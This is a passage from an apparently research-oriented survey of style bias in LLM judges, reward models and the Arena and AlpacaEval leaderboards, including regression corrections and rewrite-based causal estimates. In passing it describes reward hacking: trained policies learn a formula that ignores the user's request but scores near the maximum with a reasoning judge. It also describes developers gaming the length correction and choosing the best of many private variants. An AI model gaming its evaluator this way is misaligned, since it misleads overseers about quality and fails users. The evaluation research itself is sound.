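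People's votes can also teach a reward model to favour certain models' writing. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 1B on two collections of human preferences. One of them, PRISM, includes answers from 21 language models. The researchers trained on 25 overlapping subsets, so that each pair of answers was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. They defined memorisation of a pair as

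M = P(correct ranking when trained on the pair) − P(correct ranking when not).

They then looked for features of the answers that predicted whether the reward model would rank a pair correctly. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the answers, although the gap between people's scores for the two answers was a stronger predictor of memorisation. The reward models never saw the writers' names, so they must have relied on something in the text. They strongly favoured answers from some language models, broadly the same ones that people favoured. When people preferred an answer from a less popular model, the reward models often ranked the pair incorrectly unless they had trained on it. They seem to have learned which language models' answers people usually prefer and memorised many of the exceptions.

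This preference for popular models' writing was learned from people, so it is not self-preference, but it suggests how self-preference could spread. If a judge that favoured its own answers supplied the labels, a reward model could learn to recognise that judge's style and reward it on new prompts. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test this, and their results are associations. A smaller set of runs with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

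### Does training change the judge's taste?

Developers can use a trained model to judge the next one. If training strengthened models' preference for predictable text, each generation could make that preference stronger in the next. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether training has this effect using two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released checkpoints from successive stages of training.

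Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers gave the reading model the prompt before measuring each story's surprise, the logarithm of its perplexity. Without the prompt, short texts look unpredictable simply because they are short. For example, the one-word story "Silence" scored 6.2 without the prompt, a perplexity of nearly 500.

Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and the researchers estimated how its choice of the better story changed with surprise, with length held fixed. The table's second column shows how much the stories' surprise to the other family's base model changed from the first stage. The third column shows their surprise to the family's own final model minus their surprise to its base model, so a negative value means that training made such stories more familiar. A negative slope in the last column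 means that the judge favoured predictable stories.

| Checkpoint | Surprise to the other family | Final model's surprise minus base model's | Slope as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | +0.434 | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −0.121 | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −7.0% | −0.567 | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.581 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.243 | +0.024 |
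| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | −24.9% | −0.139 | +0.023 |
| Zephyr after DPO (final) | −24.0% | −0.325 | +0.076 |

Both families' stories became more predictable, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The stories also became more predictable to the other family's trained model, so part of the change was towards a general chatbot style. Training also gave each family a style partly its own, since 0.692 of OLMo-2's 1.015 change and 0.261 of Zephyr's 0.569 remained after the researchers subtracted the shared part.

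Training hardly changed the models' preference for predictable text when they acted as judges. From the base to the final OLMo-2 model, the preference for the more predictable story grew by about half a percentage point on an average pair, while Zephyr's estimated preference fell. The study used only ten prompts, so a small shift remains possible, with an upper 95% bound on the growth of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. Training more clearly increased how much the judges' choices depended on the length and order of the stories. When asked which story was "more creative", one Zephyr judge preferred a scrambled copy to the original 87% of the time.

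These results count against the idea that the same training makes a model both write predictably and prefer predictable writing. They also fit poorly with a simple version of the familiarity hypothesis, because Zephyr's judges did not clearly favour predictable stories at any stage. The results may differ from Wataoka and colleagues' findings because the study controlled for length, or because it used stories instead of chatbot answers. However, no judge evaluated its own family's writing, so the study did not test self-preference directly. Each pair also contained stories from two training stages, which makes it hard to separate predictability from quality.

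### Does the policy move towards its judge?

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies trained with reasoning judges eventually received almost the highest possible reward. Their scores from the separate gold judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then much faster, as if the policies had found a strategy that worked. One policy's strategy was the formula described earlier, which ignored the user's request. The judge would presumably not answer a user that way itself, so a policy can learn to score well with a judge without learning to write like it.

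The evidence for the stronger claim is incomplete. Many judges favour their own answers or those of related models even after researchers correct for quality, and style probably explains part of this. Reward models respond to the writing style of particular language models, but these studies do not trace that response to a judge that preferred its own writing, and none of them trained a policy and measured whether its writing became more like its judge's.

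*JudgeRLVR* tracks changes in style during training by measuring the perplexity of a policy's outputs under a fixed model, a method that could help fill this last gap. The judge could serve as that fixed model, but a fall in perplexity would not be enough evidence, since trained writing also becomes more predictable to unrelated models. A better test would be to train copies of one starting model with judges from two different families. If the stronger claim is right, each copy's answers should become more typical of its own judge's writing than the other copy's answers do, on a measure such as Δs_m.

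## How style inflates win rates, and regression as a correction

A model that writes the long answers its judges prefer will win more comparisons and rise in the ranking, even if its answers are no better. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how far it will rise. The two best-known corrections extend this formula to estimate how much style affected past verdicts, then remove that amount from each model's score.

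### From extra length to rating points

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes 600 tokens and the other 300. One way to measure the difference is as a share of the total:

(600 − 300) / (600 + 300) = 1/3.

Suppose also, for illustration, that each unit of this measure adds 1.2 to the log-odds of winning. The longer answers then get a bonus of 0.4, which gives them a win rate of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%. One unit of log-odds is about 174 rating points, so the bonus is about 70 points. In the July 2025 ratings mentioned earlier, only 63 points separated the first model from the tenth.

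The bonus can also reverse the order of two models. A model that would win 45% of comparisons on substance alone has log-odds of −0.2. The bonus raises this to +0.2, so the model wins 55% of comparisons and ranks above the better one.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the model's answer beats the baseline's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

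They modelled the log-odds that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as a sum of three terms:

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(ΔL / sd(ΔL)) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term is the difference in general strength. In the second, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, sd(ΔL) is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m is the effect of length on the verdicts for this model. The tanh function flattens large differences, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of three as 0.995. An answer that is already very long therefore gains little from extra length. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values account for differences in how that difficulty affects each model.

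Dubois and colleagues first fitted all the models together to estimate γ_x. They then held those values fixed and estimated the remaining numbers for each model separately, so that adding a new model would not change older scores. The last step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions:

corrected win rate = 100 × average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x),

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%.

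To test the correction, the researchers told several models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo with its standard prompt, so its score with that prompt is 50% by definition.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
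| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 percentage points, and the correction reduced that range to about 10. The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but it reduced the range only from 13.8 to 12.2 points for the June 2023 GPT-4 and from 15.2 to 12.1 for Claude 2.1. Percentage points exaggerate the remaining range because the corrected scores are closer to 50%, where the same change in log-odds covers more points. In log-odds, the correction removed 78% of the range for GPT-4 Turbo and 42% for both the June 2023 GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining difference may reflect answer quality, since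 a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be due to chance. Arena did not correct for style at the time, so its scores reflected any preference its voters had for longer answers. The closer agreement therefore suggests that GPT-4 favoured length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias.

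Models with short answers gained most. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's on average, rose 20 places. A DPO-trained version of Mistral that answered with the best of 16 samples fell eight places, and its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues report that the largest losses were among open models trained on preferences, which fits the idea that their developers' training had exploited AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers, though the researchers did not examine the training itself.

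A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaving its good ones at full length. The short answers nearly always lose, and the regression attributes those losses to length, so setting the length term to zero predicts a high win rate. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's outputs, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty that keeps φ_m small, so that the regression first attributes losses to the model's strength. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

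### Arena's style control

Arena introduced a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. *Does style matter?* (2024), the post by Li and colleagues discussed earlier, came from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. It begins with two puzzles from the leaderboard: why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

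The method adds style to the Bradley–Terry regression:

log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ · Z.

Each β is a model's strength. Z is a list of four differences between the two answers, in length and in the number of headers, bold elements and lists, and γ is a list with one coefficient for each difference. Each difference is the count for A minus the count for B, divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore matters when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but hardly at all when they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates β and γ together from all the votes, and the style-controlled leaderboard reports only β.

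LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS normalised the features before fitting, so we can't compare 0.249 directly with the illustrative 1.2. If the normalisation divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation adds 0.249 to the log-odds, or about 43 rating points, and the same advantage in lists adds about 5 points. The illustrative coefficient would match the estimate if the raw length measure had a standard deviation of about 0.21.

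The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the larger coefficient partly reflected length. Similarly, the length coefficient may reflect other features that the regression omits.

Here is how the overall ranks of several models changed:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
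| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |

Style explained both puzzles, at least in part. Controlling for it lowered GPT-4o-mini by five places and Grok-2-mini by twelve in the overall ranking, and raised Claude 3 Opus by six. On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. The post describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it rose by one place on hard prompts.

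A feature with a small coefficient can still change one model's score a lot, because the adjustment depends on the coefficient multiplied by the typical difference between that model's style and its opponents'. Length had by far the largest coefficient, but controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus two places, while controlling for formatting alone raised it eight. On the same votes, Claude 3 Opus could be 8th, 10th, 14th or 16th, depending on which features are controlled for.

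### Tone and emojis

By 2025, Arena's staff had noticed that new models sounded more emotional than older ones. LMArena's April 2025 post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and the tone of the answers to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each model's side of a conversation as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive, with instructions to ignore the topic and the user's messages.

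Length remained the strongest feature, with a coefficient of 0.238. The coefficients for tone were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004), which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 favoured emojis but Arena users did not. Voters may have liked the enthusiasm that often comes with emojis.

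Win rates without any controls show a larger difference. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Some of this gap probably comes from other differences between the models, since a more cheerful model may also be stronger or wordier. Win rates also don't rise steadily as tone becomes more positive, since very negative answers beat negative ones in 65% of comparisons. Arena suggests that this happens when users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and prefer a model that complies.

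One of the post's examples shows how tone and correctness can be confounded. A user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The answer labelled "negative" begins by telling the user that part of the question was unnecessary, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected this answer might have disliked the tone or noticed the mistake, but a regression given only the tone label will count the loss as evidence against negative tone.

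With all these features in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

The experimental version of Maverick had already caused a dispute. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and entered a version of Maverick on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", that was not the one people could download. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reprinted a statement in which Arena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules.

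The customised, experimental Maverick ranks ninth, with 1067 points, in LMArena's July 2025 ratings without style control. Its fall under the controls for style and sentiment suggests that part of its popularity came from length, formatting or tone. Comparing it with the version Meta released would measure the effect of the customisation more directly, but some of that difference could also be in substance, since a model trained to please voters may also learn to answer their questions better.

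Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### Private testing

A developer can also raise its score by testing several models in private and releasing the one that scores highest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta tested 27 anonymous variants on the main leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Academic laboratories tested none.

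Testing more variants raises the expected score of the best one, even if all of them are equally good. Votes are a sample, so each estimated strength contains some error, and

E[max(β̂_1, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k].

A developer who publishes the highest of N estimates will usually publish one that is too high by luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

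LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, and their 17-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 15. But Singh and colleagues argue that developers can exploit exactly this kind of noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger models, however, is about 2.2 standard errors, so those versions probably did differ in their appeal to voters.

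The more important disagreement is about how much a developer gains by choosing among variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. LMArena calculates that a developer who tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive after release.

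A rough calculation supports LMArena on the part of the gain that comes from luck. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a model's log-odds is about 2/√3000, or 6 rating points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good models will on average be overrated by 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points. With only 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 would be overrated by about 22 points. To gain 100 points by choosing among ten variants, a developer would need their true scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points.

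Variants in development do differ, however, and one can gain because its style appeals to voters as well as because it is a better model. LMArena's argument that any substantial gain must come from a better model leaves out style, though the company also argues that helping developers find their best model is useful. Choosing the most popular of 27 variants is best-of-n selection applied to models instead of answers, with voters as the judge. New votes will correct for luck in the winner's score, but not for an advantage in style, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones.

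In its first reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because the policy doesn't stop a company from testing dozens of models and releasing the one with the highest score.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit several variants, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Cohere, which employs several of the paper's authors, competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena earns money by selling evaluations to model developers, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

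Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Companies may still test several variants, and Arena shares the results with them privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score.

### Training on Arena's data

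Companies also receive data from these tests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with open weights had received 29.7% between them. When the researchers ran three variants of their own model instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. LMArena replied that open models account for 40.9% of the comparisons, and said the paper had put the figure at 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models, with 8.9%, separately from models that only have open weights, and the two groups together come to 38.6%.

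To estimate how much Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. MMLU tests broad knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
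| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports a 112% relative gain in win rate, while the knowledge score stayed level or fell slightly. In rating points, the gain would be about 200. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a language model as judge and no human votes, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would score on Arena itself. That objection is fair as to the size of the gain, but the same data would presumably help with human voters too.

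This experiment shows that a model can specialise in Arena's kind of prompt, but not how much of the gain came from style. Arena's users ask many coding questions, puzzles and mathematics problems, and practice on these would improve the substance of a model's answers to similar ones. Also, 7.3% of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU can't show whether a model has become better at open-ended requests. Measuring the length and formatting of the three models' answers, or repeating the comparison with style control, would have helped to separate the effects of style and substance.

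### How Arena applies style control today

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. LMArena's released ranking code treats style as one kind of "contextual feature" in a Bradley–Terry regression, so the same method works for other features.

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted these votes. The votes showed two new biases. Users tended to prefer the answer on the left, and they tended to prefer answers from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. The second bias may reflect a preference for a consistent style, but users may also have chosen that organisation's model in the first place because they liked its answers.

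The search leaderboard is an exception. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat, and made the uncorrected ranking the default there while it studied the difference. Readers of a search answer may want a quick fact with a source, so a coefficient learned from chat could adjust their votes in the wrong direction.

### What the regressions can't correct

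Both methods use verdicts on answers as the models wrote them, without assigning lengths at random. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality can rise together, and planned randomised trials to deal with this.

Suppose the length coefficient is 1.2, but only half of it reflects a taste for length, and the other half exists because longer answers contain more useful information. The 600-token model should then keep 0.2 of its 0.4 log-odds, which gives it a win rate of 55% and a lead of 35 points. The correction removes the full 0.4 and wrongly rates the two models as equal. A user who needs the extra information would be better served by the uncorrected ranking, which overstates the lead but puts the right model first.

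The error can also go in the opposite direction. If models tend to write more when a question is too hard for them, their long answers will often be wrong and will lose for that reason. The regression will then underestimate the judge's preference for length and remove too little of the inflation.

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator: the model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. They aim to measure the model's effect apart from this one. But a fuller explanation also takes more words, so they state as an assumption that one would want to compare two models as if their answers had the same length. This is reasonable when the extra length is padding, but less so for a request such as a detailed travel plan, where a model that wrote half as much probably did half the work.

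A regression can also remove only the effects of features its designers list. Before April 2025 Arena's version had no term for tone, so a cheerful model kept whatever advantage its cheerfulness gave it. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard from Scale AI, controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, because a voter may be less patient with a slow answer. These lists also leave out a judge's preference for its own answers. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 judge, Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo's, compared with 32.7% from GPT-4 and 28.2% from Claude 3 Opus. All three judges nevertheless ranked the five models they compared in the same order. The policy described earlier that beat Gemini 2.0 Flash with a formula also scored highly despite style control, because the formula didn't depend on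 length or markup.

Even a listed feature enters the regression only as a count. A header that helps the reader find a section of a long manual counts the same as a header above a two-line reply. If voters reward the first and dislike the second, the coefficient will fall between the two effects and describe neither accurately.

The same problem affects prompts. Arena's formula uses the same length coefficient for all prompts, so opposite preferences can cancel out. Suppose that half the prompts ask for stories, where the judge's true coefficient is +1.2, and half ask for facts, where it is −1.2. If most models' lengths don't depend on the kind of prompt, the pooled coefficient will be close to zero and the correction will do almost nothing. Now suppose a developer enters a model that writes twice as much as its rivals on stories and half as much on facts. It gets a bonus of 0.4 on both and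 wins 60% of all comparisons. Its answers are, on balance, no longer than its rivals', and the regression attributes the whole 70 points to strength.

Some of that lead might be deserved, because people often want short facts and long stories. But if the judge were just rewarding padding in the stories, the pooled coefficient wouldn't show it. AlpacaEval's version has a separate length coefficient for each model, but that coefficient is also an average over all 805 instructions. The term for an instruction's difficulty doesn't help, because it changes the expected win rate on that instruction but not the effect of length.

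Real judges vary in this way. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested generally gave long answers higher scores but gave verbose mathematics solutions lower ones, and Arena's search voters responded to style differently from its chat voters. Variation within a prompt matters even more in training, where a policy can learn a different habit for each kind of request. A length correction that works on average can also fail when someone picks the best of many answers to a single prompt. Fitting separate coefficients for each kind of prompt would reduce the problem, but it would make every estimate less certain by dividing the votes into smaller groups, and someone would have to guess in advance which kinds of prompt differ.

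## Measuring the effect of style by rewriting answers

Rewriting answers lets an experimenter choose their length, whereas a regression on votes has to use the lengths the models produced. If a rewrite changes only an answer's style and the judge's score changes, the style caused the difference in score, regardless of why some models write longer answers.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a version of this point for a panel of judges. In their model, each judge's score is a weighted sum of an answer's quality q and some irrelevant feature c, such as formatting. In one possible panel, judges A and B score q + c, while C and D score q − c. In another, A and B are unchanged, but C and D score c − q, so they reward formatting and penalise quality. If q and c are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the four judges' scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both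 panels. No number of scored answers can then distinguish the panels, but adding formatting to a single answer can, because it lowers C's and D's scores in the first panel and raises them in the second.

A regression on votes also includes each answer's length and markup, but it still has no measure of quality.

### The average treatment effect

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, apply the standard definition of a causal effect to reward models. Let W be an attribute that an answer either has (1) or lacks (0), such as being long. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be two versions of one answer that differ only in W, and let R be the score. The average treatment effect is

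ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))],

averaged over prompts and answers. The effect can differ between answers that already have the attribute and answers that lack it, so they also define a separate average for each group. The average for answers that lack it is closer to what a policy could gain by taking up a new habit.

The difference in average score between answers with an attribute and answers without it is a confounded measure of the attribute's effect, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Suppose a reward model deducts two points for typos and gives no weight to mood. If half of the negative film reviews contain typos and only a tenth of the positive ones do, positive reviews will score 0.8 points higher on average, and the model will appear to reward cheerfulness. Collecting more reviews makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

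### Rewriting an answer twice

Usually only one version of an answer exists, so someone has to write the other. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o and told it to change only the attribute being studied, but it changed other things too. To show this problem, they took film reviews that began with a vowel, added typos to a share of the words, and asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant. The true effect of the first letter on a reward model's score should be about zero.

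One review that began with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6 from FsfairX, a reward model discussed earlier. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, the score rose to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. RATE therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, and compares the two rewrites, which both have correct spelling. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero.

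Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of answer y that sets the attribute to w. For an answer that has the attribute, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and for an answer that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Averaging over all answers gives the estimated ATE. Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average under two assumptions:

- The accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when it adds the attribute as when it removes it.
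- The score is a sum, R = f(W, Z) + g(ξ), where Z stands for features that the rewriter never touches and ξ for those it may change by accident.

In the proof, g(ξ) has the same expected value for both texts in each comparison because both have been through the rewriter. It therefore cancels, leaving f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), the effect of the attribute.

The paper's appendix lists the scores that another reward model, ArmoRM, gave to eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of everyday questions, and to GPT-4o's longer and shorter versions of them. From these scores one can work out both estimates of the effect of length, shown here in thousandths of a point:

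| Subject of the answer | Original version | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First-person shooter games | short | +37.9 | +7.3 |
| Solid-state drives | short | +39.7 | +10.3 |
| Foil in the sun | short | +16.8 | −8.7 |
| Industrialisation and communism | short | +21.9 | +7.5 |
| Baseball and cricket | long | +7.6 | −7.5 |
| Gravity | long | +1.7 | +5.4 |
| The website Digg | long | +23.8 | −3.4 |
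| Bombing a hurricane | long | +0.9 | +5.4 |
| Average | | +18.8 | +2.0 |

With one rewrite, the longer version seems better in all eight cases. With two rewrites, the average effect is about a ninth as large, and eight answers are too few to distinguish it from zero.

### What RATE found in real reward models

Reber and colleagues compared RATE with the confounded shortcut on full datasets, using several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. The shortcut gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. They conclude that the "length bias" of these models may be mainly an artefact of how people had measured it.

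They also looked at OffsetBias, the version of FsfairX trained to remove several biases. By RATE's estimate, its length bias had fallen by less than the shortcut suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complex answers. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar side effect, a stronger preference for lists.

These results are a reason to distrust simple correlations between score and length, such as those Fein and colleagues reported for newer reward models, because some of that correlation could come from longer answers being better. Reber and colleagues did not test the early reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied, so the RATE results do not show that those models were free of length bias.

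### Where the assumptions can fail

Reber and colleagues present their theorem as proof that the method can work, not that it always will. The first assumption is hard to meet for length. Shortening an answer removes details, and lengthening it again adds different ones, or padding. In the eight examples above, rewriting answers to the other length and back raised the scores of the short originals by 0.025 on average but lowered those of the long originals by 0.009. The short originals may have been more carelessly written. But if the long ones lost useful detail, RATE measured the effect of GPT-4o's elaboration rather than the effect of a naturally detailed answer.

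An accidental change that reverses along with the attribute is worse, because the second rewrite doesn't cancel it. When GPT-4o made one answer negative in tone, a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" offer became a list of what it "is unable to" offer. ArmoRM's score for the answer fell from 0.107 to 0.039, and returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the tone positive again. RATE counts this difference as an effect of sentiment, but the negative version was probably also false.

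He, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some weak evidence in *RewardExplainer* that errors depend on whether a behaviour is added or removed. They trained a model to describe, in its own words, which behaviours a reward model favours, partly because a list of attributes fixed in advance can miss some. They then tested each description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In their best results for FsfairX, adding the behaviour raised the score 65% of the time, removing it lowered the score 59% of the time, and both tests succeeded 48% of the time. A rewriter that slightly improves every answer it edits would produce the gap between 65% and 59%, but so would a reward model that responds unevenly to additions and removals.

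The second assumption, that effects add up, fails for formatting. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program to delete formatting from 18,537 answers, leaving every other character in place. They scored the answers with a small reward model built on Qwen3 1.7B. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the two separate effects.

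List markers were worth 0.028 in an answer that kept its headers and bold, and 0.485 − 0.174 = 0.311 in an answer that had lost them. If a rewriter tended to strip headers and bold while adding or removing lists, RATE's estimate would be close to 0.311. The correct figure for the untouched answers is 0.028, about eleven times smaller.

Researchers can partly check an estimate on any dataset by dropping some of the answers to change how strongly the attribute is correlated with another feature, then seeing whether the estimate changes. Reber and colleagues did this for helpfulness and complexity. The shortcut's estimate rose as the two became more correlated, while RATE's changed much less.

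### Why ignoring style isn't enough

Ji and colleagues built SciStyleBench, a benchmark of 600 research ideas with 15 variants each. They use three measures because a judge that gives everything the same score also looks unbiased. The variants that change an idea's substance are "enriched" (with added information), "hollow" (without support) and "flawed" (with a logical weakness). Four more variants combine changes, such as a flawed idea stated with great confidence.

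The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures stability under restyling. The paper defines it with a plain version as the reference and a paraphrase as a control:

SBI = E|(J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|.

The plain version's score cancels, so the index is the average absolute difference between the scores of the styled version and the paraphrase. Like RATE, it compares two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting cancels out. But because the index uses absolute differences, random variation in a judge's scores also raises it, and it doesn't show which styles the judge likes.

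The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the idea with better substance scores higher. Each pair compares enriched with plain, plain with hollow, or plain with flawed. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain prose scores higher than a weak idea in persuasive prose. A tie counts as a failure on both measures.

A judge that gives every idea the same score gets a perfect SBI of zero, and also zero for SRR and AWR. OpenReviewer, the earlier example of such a judge, had an SBI of 0.078 and zero for the other two.

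Ji and colleagues tested four general-purpose judges, first alone and then with a trained helper model. The helper reads the idea, names its style and tells the judge what not to reward. These are averages over three settings, which differ in the background literature the judge receives:

| Judge | SBI alone | SBI with helper | SRR alone | SRR with helper | AWR alone | AWR with helper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
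| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.639 | 0.379 | 0.800 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.953 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.979 | 0.624 | 0.143 | 0.570 | 0.117 | 0.943 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.278 | 0.506 | 0.457 | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 | 0.494 | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.633 | 0.833 |
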